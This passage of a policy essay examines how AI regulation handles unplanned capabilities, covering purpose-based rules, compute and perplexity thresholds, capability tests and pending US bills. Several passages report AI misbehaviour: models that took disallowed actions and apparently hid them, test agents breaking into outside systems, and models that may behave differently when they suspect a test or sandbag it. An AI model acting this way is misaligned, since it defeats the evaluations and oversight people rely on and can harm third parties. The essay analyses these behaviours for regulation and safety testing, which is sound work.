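The Slovenian text kept the original logic that a general-purpose system has no purpose of its own, so the law need not apply until somebody gives it one. This puts the duties on the business that knows how it will use the system, but that business may be a small firm that did not train the model and cannot examine its training data. The approach also does not address abilities that are dangerous before anyone adopts a regulated purpose, such as skill at breaking into software.

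The Council's version a year later moved some of the duties back to the developer, who could avoid them by stating in the instructions that nobody should use the system for anything high-risk. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the developer had good reason to think people would misuse the system. Even so, a developer could have changed whether the rules applied to a model by adding a sentence to its manual, without changing what the model could do.

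Parliament stopped tying the rules for foundation models to a particular use. These models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and Parliament's text required their developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release. ChatGPT had come out six days before the Council settled its position. By the time Parliament voted, millions of people were using one product for purposes that the 2021 proposal would have put in different risk classes.

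The final Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many different tasks competently. Developers of such models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Whether a model is in this group depends partly on a compute threshold.

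These rules would apply to a model like Mythos Preview once it was on the EU market, whether or not its developer intended it to write exploits. Under the 2021 proposal, the developer could have called it a programming assistant and had few duties.

The Act still classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their purpose, and a business that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. Some exemptions also depend on purpose, including those for AI made and used solely for scientific research and for systems used exclusively for military purposes. These exemptions make the declared purpose more important, because a developer who qualifies for one avoids the Act's rules altogether.

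### Banning AI research by its goal

Some proposals would regulate AI research based on its goal. The best-known is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

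The statement is a short call for action and has no details of how a ban would work. A government could write the ban as a rule about results, which would prohibit building any system above a certain level of ability. It could also write it as a rule about aims, which would prohibit research intended to produce superintelligence or require a licence for it.

There is a good case for a rule about aims. A company that cannot openly state its goal will find it harder to get the money, staff and computing power that most large projects need. A ban would also give employees something definite to report. If a company said it was building a customer-service model while its internal plans described superintelligence, prosecutors could use the plans against it, much as they used Pfizer's sales practices. They would not have to wait for a disaster or prove that the project would have succeeded.

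A rule of this kind also catches the people who pose the most risk, because someone trying to build a dangerous system is more likely to succeed than someone who is not. Companies deliberately pursued most of the recent rise in AI capability. A ban that stopped even half of the deliberate work could delay superintelligence considerably, even though it would miss every accidental advance.

Secrecy weakens this argument but does not defeat it. Cohen mentions the revelations in the late 1990s about biological weapons programmes in Iraq and the former Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and broken it on a huge scale. The treaty did not stop that programme, but it forced the Soviet Union to hide it and gave other countries grounds to object when they learned of it.

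The more serious difficulty is that an AI developer can describe its aim truthfully and still tell a regulator almost nothing about whether the ban applies. A company training a frontier model wants it to be better at reasoning, programming, research and many other things, an aim that fits both an ordinary commercial product and a step towards superintelligence. If officials treat general improvement as the forbidden goal, the ban covers nearly all frontier development. Requiring an explicit plan to build superintelligence would limit it to companies that write one down.

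Licensing by narrower goals would work little better. A licence requirement for "training models to find security flaws" would have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI said it had trained directly for that skill. It might not have applied to Mythos Preview, which was better at attacks, because its developer had not said the same. Research methods are just as hard to sort by purpose. A licensing board in 2017 would have had little reason to refuse the transformer, a network tested mainly on translation.

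Applicants would also adapt by stating vague goals. About 70 per cent of NIH-funded papers strayed outside their grant's categories, and an AI company that strayed from its declared goal in this way could lose its licence.

Regulators could copy the "achieves" clause of the 2026 biology policy and ban research that produces a dangerous ability, whatever its aim. Jackson could tell that something had gone wrong because his mice died, but an AI developer would have to test for the ability to discover it, and a company that had truthfully declared another goal might never think to run that test.

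## Rules triggered by training compute or general capability

A threshold rule applies regardless of a model's purpose, so the imaginary firm with the translation model would have the same duties as a firm building a hacking tool, provided both used enough computation. A threshold can therefore cover an advance that nobody aimed at.

Krauss found that unexpected discoveries tend to follow new tools. This seems to support rules triggered by training compute or general capability, because a regulator can track the most powerful new models without knowing what discoveries they will lead to.

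The four clearly unplanned AI cases, from GPT-3's programming to Mythos Preview's exploits, fit this idea fairly well. Each involved a model that was its developer's largest or most capable when it appeared, so a regulator who studied only such models would have studied the right ones. But people examine big new models more closely than small ones, so surprises in big models are more likely to become famous. A regulator could also have observed GPT-3 for 20 months without thinking of chain-of-thought prompting.

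The argument from tools also favours watching whichever models are most powerful at the time, but a fixed compute threshold identifies those models only for a while. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train, and PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Both are below the level at which European or American law now requires a developer to assess a model's dangers.

### The thresholds now in law

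*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the EU AI Act's two tiers with American laws. The EU presumes that a model in the upper tier poses "systemic risk".

California, New York and Illinois have all chosen a higher number.

| Law | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10²³ operations | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
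| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European AI Office | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model; large developers must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Much the same as California's |
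| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit |

The three state laws define a "large" developer as one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. CSIS describes California's law as covering only models from such developers. But the law's text, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires smaller developers to publish a report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

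New York's definitions, in the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026), are almost word for word the same. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office rulemaking power (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It is the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028 under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

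GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as apparently coordinated. Their shared definitions save companies work, but also mean that a model not covered by one state's law isn't covered by the other two.

These laws apply whatever a model's purpose, but the duties they impose cover a narrower set of risks. California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A large developer that discovered a different kind of danger could satisfy the duty to assess catastrophic risks without investigating that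 danger.

Even hacking is only partly covered. Read literally, the cyberattack clause applies to a model acting without supervision, and the clause on expert help mentions only weapons. A model that wrote exploits for a person directing every step might fall under neither clause.

### How to estimate training compute

Outsiders usually estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

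C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens. To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. PaLM had 540 billion weights and learned from 780 billion tokens, which gives

C ≈ 6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴.

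This matches the figure Wei and colleagues reported.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the maximum speed of each chip, the share of that speed they actually reached and the length of the run. For example, 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days. An inspector could check this figure against records of chips and electricity.

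Companies rarely publish the numbers that either method needs, so outsiders guess. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had thought they used about 650 billion weights for each token and learned from 120 tokens per weight, which works out at about 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations. The new guess was 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight:

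C ≈ 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵.

The first guess puts the models at three times the American threshold and the second puts them below it.

Compute still has a practical advantage over any measure of ability, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. California's law covers anyone who has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to exceed its threshold, which is earlier than a rule based on test scores could apply.

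### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Nesov made the revision because of a disclosure from Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations each. He added that many used far less, and that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

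The table shows which thresholds would cover models of three sizes. The first two sizes are Nesov's guesses and the third is invented.

| Training compute | EU, lower tier | EU, upper tier | The three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Only if designated | No |

A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations therefore falls outside all three state laws but inside the EU's upper tier, whose compute threshold is a tenth of theirs.

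Counting later training does not change this much. The state laws already include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes to an earlier model, and backslashN reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure also includes reinforcement learning. The two counts may differ if Anthropic builds one model on top of another, because 凤凰网 says the disclosed figure is for single training runs, while the laws add the developer's later changes to the original run. For example, a run of 7 × 10²⁵ followed by 4 × 10²⁵ of training on the same model would exceed the legal threshold.

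Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could widen the gap in the other direction. The state laws do not expressly count the compute used to train the stronger model. CSIS notes that an earlier version of New York's bill had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed it.

High revenue doesn't make the rules cover models below the compute threshold either. A developer counts as "large" only if it has both enough revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic may well qualify, since McCandlish's statement covers most of its models, not all, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more compute than that. But the safety framework a large developer must publish applies only to its frontier models, which excludes any model below the threshold, however capable.

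The European AI Office can designate a model for the upper tier even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. California considered a weaker version, in which the attorney general would have reported dangerous smaller developers to the legislature, but dropped it. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Designation is useful when officials know that a small model is dangerous, but often nobody has told them about an unplanned ability.

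How much this matters depends on which models are dangerous. backslashN thinks the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov is less worried because, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and this year's better methods cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

That margin may not last. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a level of ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in 2023 would take about 5 × 10²³ in 2026. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, it would take less than 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's upper tier.

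A legislature would have to lower the compute threshold every year to keep covering models of the same ability, but might have to raise it to cover only the leading models if companies keep building larger ones. CSIS mentions both possibilities. The leading models matter most for unplanned advances because new abilities are likely to appear in them first. Lower thresholds are better suited to known dangers that can now be reproduced with less compute.

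Training compute is also a poor guide to a model's capability. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 15 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. OpenAI's o3 is not among the top three, although it scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a threshold that would take better algorithms into account. It uses perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss:

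perplexity = e^(average of −ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a four-token sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average about 1.15, so the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely options.

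Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the average penalty on OpenAI's test code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. Pachocki wrote "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and added that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Under one proposal, developers would agree not to pass a common limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The proposal addresses unplanned advances in particular, because it uses the general trend to predict when surprises are likely.

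Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute, because it falls when a company discovers a better training method and gets a stronger model from the same number of operations. It also fits the comparison with a new instrument better, since it tracks how good the instrument is rather than the resources used to build it.

Kaplan's reply raises three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises in Japanese. Perplexity does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can change their perplexity score by changing how they set up training or format the test. And a limit on perplexity could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

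OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in that period, so a limit set a little below GPT-4's perplexity would have missed one of the largest changes in what models could do. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may explain some of the flatness.

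Differences in how companies divide text into tokens also make their penalties hard to compare, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one quarter. If the word is a single token for one model, its penalty is 1.39. If the other model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average penalty per token is 0.69, although its prediction is no better. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters would solve this. The companies would also need a shared set of test text, because each currently tests on its own code.

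Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A company could make the manipulation less obvious by giving such tokens a probability of e^(−100). If one token in every thousand contained a Z, this would add 0.1 to the average penalty. That is nearly eight months of progress at OpenAI's pace since February 2026, so a model well past a limit could appear safely short of it.

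An auditor who could read the training code would probably spot this trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick or a better method. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit. They think companies would notice the worst abuses and could improve the standard over time. They are more concerned about an "overhang", in which companies keep finding better algorithms under the limit, then advance very quickly once it is lifted or broken.

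Several of these objections are weaker if crossing the threshold triggers closer scrutiny instead of a halt. Companies would have less reason to manipulate the perplexity figure or switch to reinforcement learning, and the overhang would not build up because training could continue. A perplexity trigger would still not cover later training, which would need a separate trigger.

### Capability indices as triggers

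An index of general capability could fill that gap. A model's score on Epoch AI's index rises whether the improvement comes from pre-training, reinforcement learning or better tools. Mythos Preview was well above trend on Anthropic's general index, so a rule tied to that index could have prompted a closer look even if nobody had suspected the model's skill at writing exploits.

The scores are not precise enough for a legal threshold. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range is nearly seven points wide, which is roughly half a year of progress at the former pace on Anthropic's similar index. If the legal threshold were 155, officials could not confidently say whether the model exceeded it. A regulator could cover every model whose range crossed the threshold, but that would include some that should have been left out.

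Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. One more degree on a thermometer always means the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same improvement in AI. This is a serious problem for claims that progress has doubled in speed, but it matters less for a trigger, which only has to establish whether a model is above or below a line. The choice of tests can still change which of two models ranks higher, so somebody would have to decide which tests count and when to replace them.

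Capability tests may need to be replaced often. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI research skills are becoming harder to test. Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was already useless for comparing newer models because Mythos Preview had achieved a perfect score on it.

An index, like the loss, is an average, so a large gain in one skill may hardly affect it. If an index gave equal weight to 40 tests, a model that went from 10 to 90 per cent on one test and stayed the same on the rest would gain only two points. And because developers must train a model before they can score it, an index would trigger a rule later than a compute threshold would.

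### Covering the company instead of the model

Some of these difficulties arise because the laws classify models individually. A rule could instead cover all of a developer's models, including small, distilled and unreleased ones, once the developer's revenue, research spending or total computing power passed a set level. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's chart includes three unreleased models, the latest of them markedly more capable than its best public one. California's law requires a report on a new model only when the developer makes the model available to outsiders, although large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

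A company-wide rule suits unplanned advances because nobody knows which of a company's models will produce the next one, and the company is easier to identify in advance.

A spending test would include a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet, which a revenue test would miss. A Michigan bill described by CSIS covers a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer's models cost more than $100 million in total over the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the aim was to reach cheap but capable models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million but depended on a great deal of earlier work.

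Rules could also be triggered by a company's total computing power, and Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they divide theirs. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit how much of it a company may use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work toward the limit than let companies avoid it by relabeling their research. They also treat work that uses little computation as negligible, which is sensible if the aim is to slow progress, but Wei's team discovered chain-of-thought prompting without retraining a model. A rule meant to catch surprises should use total computing power only to decide which companies it covers, and then include their experiments that use little computation too.

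Company-wide rules would also cover harmless small models. A large developer may have hundreds of these, and full safety assessments for all of them would waste effort that could go to the dangerous models. Lighter duties, such as recording what each model was trained to do and what testers found, would be easier to justify. Company-wide rules could also miss a small company or university group that makes a dangerous discovery with a cheap model, because it would fall below any company threshold high enough to spare ordinary start-ups. Regulators would therefore still need the power to designate individual models.

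## Capability tests as a condition of release

A regulator can use training compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but finding out what a model can do requires testing it. Under a test-based rule, the results determine whether the developer may release the model, and with what safeguards. Testing can reveal an ability that nobody aimed at or predicted, but only if somebody runs the right test. The rule therefore depends on the testers' list of dangers, much as a declared-purpose rule depends on the developer's list of goals.

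### From a list of risks to a decision

The tester may work for the developer, a government or a private auditor. They choose risk categories, build tasks for each, try to bring out the model's best performance and compare the results with a threshold. Someone then decides whether to release the model. An unplanned ability can be missed at any of these steps, as Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview shows.

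Anthropic carried out the assessment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The assessment covered four categories: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, harmful actions by the model itself, and automated research fast enough to threaten international security. Such a policy requires no tasks and sets no threshold for abilities outside its categories. The categories can include dangers that no model poses yet, but only if someone has thought of them.

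The choice of tasks further limits what the tests can find. For new biological weapons, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct catastrophic scenarios and had experts judge them. Every plan, whether from a participant or a model working with tools, had critical shortcomings. In a separate test, new for this assessment, Mythos Preview nearly matched leading experts at designing biological sequences, which no earlier model had done. The planning exercise alone would probably not have revealed that. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on two experts to probe the model, so the results depended heavily on what those two thought to ask.

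Anthropic's elicitation was thorough. Its testers gave the model search and research tools, let it reason at length, studied its failures to improve the prompts, and used a version without safeguards so that the model would not refuse. For automated tests, they reported the highest score from any version. But testers can only use techniques they know about. A careful tester in 2020 could have taken all these steps with GPT-3 and still missed chain-of-thought prompting.

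Expert probing and trials with human participants take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, then used automated tests to check that the later version had comparable abilities. If an ability appeared late in training and no automated test covered it, both sets of tests would miss it. Anthropic also found, late in the process, oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

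Thresholds are often less exact than the scores. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" people make new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already meet this threshold if it is read literally, because they make people more productive in general. It therefore asked whether using the model was like having constant access to a world-leading expert, decided that it was not, and said it would probably revise the wording. That interpretation is reasonable, but the same company wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and chose how to read the result.

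Mythos Preview scored so high on many of the most objective tests that they no longer showed where its limits were, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and staff impressions. It concluded that the model could not compress two years of research progress into one, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy linked each threshold to a required set of safeguards. The version adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, and a designated officer makes the final decision. This discretion allows the officer to take an unexpected danger into account, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company has broken its own rules.

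### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a set of tests covers 80 per cent of the relevant kinds of ability and detects 70 per cent of those it covers. The share it catches is

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56,

or 56 per cent. Better elicitation raises only the second number. Even perfect detection would leave the total at 80 per cent, because a tester cannot detect an ability that no task involves.

Tests probably catch unplanned abilities less often than this average. Suppose they cover 95 per cent of the abilities that developers aimed at but only half of the others, and still detect 70 per cent of the abilities they cover. They would then catch about 67 per cent of the planned abilities and 35 per cent of the unplanned ones. All these numbers are invented, and nobody can measure coverage properly without a list of everything models can do.

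A second calculation concerns rare events. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 independent trials and the model never does the dangerous thing. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 occurrences in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above 0.03 per cent would take about 10,000 trials with no occurrences.

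Even a low success rate can be dangerous for an ability such as writing exploits, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.3 per cent chance of success, 1,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that the success rate in tests matches the rate in real use, but attackers may have better prompts and tools than the testers.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

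In the assessment its policy required, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It expected the risk from new chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if the model became generally available. Anthropic still withheld the model from general release, but according to a footnote in the system card, this decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. Anthropic made it because the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers during security testing that the policy did not require.

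Applied as written, the formal tests would apparently have allowed Anthropic to release the most capable hacking model described until then. This is strong evidence against making a fixed list the only ground for stopping a release.

It is also evidence in favour of testing. Although Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, its security researchers looked for them and found them before release. They had tested earlier models for similar skills, so they did not find these by chance. In effect, the company was checking for more dangers than its policy listed, and it was free to act on them. A regulator may not have that freedom, because a company can challenge an order that goes beyond the dangers named in the law.

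A different kind of test, a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely, did less well. Anthropic held the review, its first of this kind, because early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and it wanted to check that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. The model passed, but the review did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which appeared in later use. Anthropic reports that its models have, in rare instances, taken actions that were clearly not allowed, and in even rarer ones seemed to hide them deliberately.

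A one-day review is likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model did something alarming in one session out of 10,000, a review of 1,000 sessions would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Staff who ran 100,000 sessions over the following weeks would see it about ten times if they were paying attention. Ordinary use also puts the model in situations that testers would not think to create.

This is an argument for releasing models in stages, so that a developer can learn from wider use before everyone has access. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first. But the early stages can also cause harm. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes newly disclosed cases in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems, including government websites. A rule that takes effect only at public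 release comes too late to prevent such break-ins.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a model identifies a likely test in 90 per cent of alignment evaluations, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend.

That alone would not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. The most important figure is how often it has the same suspicion in real use. If that figure is also 90 per cent, the suspicion does not help the model tell tests from real use, and the results may hold in real use too. If it is 5 per cent, the model could behave well in almost every test and badly in most real work.

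Clean trials can be much weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. If the model in the 1,000 clean trials suspected a test 90 per cent of the time, and would misbehave only when it did not, then only about 100 of the trials could have revealed misbehaviour. The true rate of misbehaviour in sessions where it suspects nothing could then be as high as 3 per cent.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for capability tests, since a working exploit is harder to fake than good behavior. But the model could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for sandbagging. It also looked inside the network for signs of suspicion that the model did not express, and experimented with suppressing them. These internal checks are promising because they can work even when a test isn't perfectly realistic, but researchers have to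 find the right internal signal.

Sandbagging is a worse problem for unplanned abilities than for planned ones. A low score looks odd if developers trained the model for the skill, but not if nobody expected the model to have it.

### Searching without a list

Some researchers have tried to find abilities without deciding in advance what to look for. The clearest example is *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, by Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in which one language model acted as a scientist and another as its subject, though the same model could play both roles.

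The scientist model proposes a task and a way to score it. A filter rejects the proposal if it is not interestingly different from earlier tasks. The subject then attempts the task, and a program or a model judges the answer. The task and the result go into an archive, which the scientist model uses when it proposes the next task. A surprising success or failure can therefore lead the scientist model into an area that nobody had planned to explore.

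Lu and colleagues tried this on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. The method generated thousands of distinct tasks, which they grouped into dozens of areas of ability and failure. In their survey, people's judgements mostly agreed with the automated scores.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) describes an earlier method that is easier to control but less open-ended. A person names a behaviour and a language model writes the test questions. The team produced 154 sets of questions this way and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions. The method makes it practical to test for many behaviours, but somebody still has to name each one.

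Automated discovery goes further, but the scientist model can only propose tasks that it can describe and that something can score. Short puzzles fit well, but testing a network attack that would take an expert 20 hours requires a realistic network, which is much more work to build. The method also varies the tasks more than the way it elicits the model's abilities. It could have given GPT-3 thousands of kinds of reasoning problem, recorded failures on many of them, and never tried a prompt containing examples with the reasoning written out.

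Open-ended search also needs expert reviewers, because a list of several thousand successes does not show which one is dangerous. Fleming's contemporaries also saw spoiled culture dishes, without discovering penicillin. A regulator could reasonably ask developers to reserve part of their testing time for open-ended search and to have security and biology experts review what it finds, but it would be hard to set a pass mark. The search is better used to add to the list of required tests than to replace it.

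### Licensing, from proposal to federal practice

The idea of making release depend on tests is older than Mythos Preview. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gave three reasons why frontier models need special rules. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first reason, the "unexpected capabilities problem", was that dangerous abilities can arise without warning and may stay hidden until after release. The second was that developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm, and the third was that dangerous models can spread quickly.

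Anderljung and colleagues proposed creating a process for setting safety standards, requiring developers to give regulators information about frontier models, and enforcing the standards, which could go as far as requiring a licence to develop or release one. Developers would assess dangerous capabilities before release, let outsiders examine the model, and reassess it as new information arrived.

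Under the proposal, experts would revise the standards as they learned more, and a licensing authority with a broad enough mandate could refuse a model for a danger that the standards did not mention. This is a sensible answer to the problem that the proposal put first, but someone still has to notice the danger before the authority can act on it. The proposal's duty to reassess models after release also implies that tests before release will miss some abilities.

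OpenAI publicly supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS, but the federal government later became more worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI. Mythos Preview helped change that attitude, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to the model's announcement in April. An ability that Anthropic had not set out to create therefore did much to revive the case for testing models before release.

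In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would allow developers to release models only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because nobody has a general test for models equivalent to a toxicity test for drugs. Toxicity matters whatever a drug is used for, but a model's harms depend on what people ask it to do.

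The milder order that followed in June, Executive Order 14409, set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October, practice had moved closer to licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system under a framework that the administration had not published, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

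The White House also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Because the framework is unpublished, officials may be free to add to those three areas. In principle, they could object to a model because of a danger nobody had listed, or for reasons unrelated to danger. A company also could not prepare for tests it had not seen. If the arrangement depends on cooperation, it may fail when a developer and the government disagree.

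### Three bills before Congress

Three bills would give testing a stronger basis in law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill with Jay Obernolte in July 2026, and Trahan released a revised version in November. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have circulated a draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

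| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the tests follow | A closed definition of catastrophic risk | The conditions for approval | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who can add a danger | Congress | Depends on who sets the conditions | The government, by changing the standards |
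| Can officials stop a release for an unlisted danger? | Not under the July text's emergency power | Only if the conditions allow it | Apparently, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most explicit list. It closely follows California's definition of a catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the risk be foreseeable, but adds help with a cyber weapon to the ways a model can cause the harm.

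The addition is useful because it could cover a model that writes exploits for a human attacker. But the bill appeared three months after Mythos Preview had made that danger widely known. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision added a category for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Legislators can add categories in response to surprises while a bill is still a draft, but after it becomes law they would have to pass an amendment.

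The July text does let officials update other parts of the system. A new under secretary must review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. Private verifiers propose their own tests and explain how they will keep them current. They can lose their licences if technology makes their methods obsolete, or if a model they verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded and they had not warned about the problem. A verifier therefore has some reason to look beyond the obvious tests. But all this work uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the rulemaking section gives the under secretary no power to extend it.

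The full assessments are also limited to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The definition of a frontier model uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. The under secretary may raise this threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's activities if its model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That phrase depends on the closed definition, so an unlisted danger would not be enough to allow this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July text, makes the related complaint that the government could see a great deal but act only on large events.

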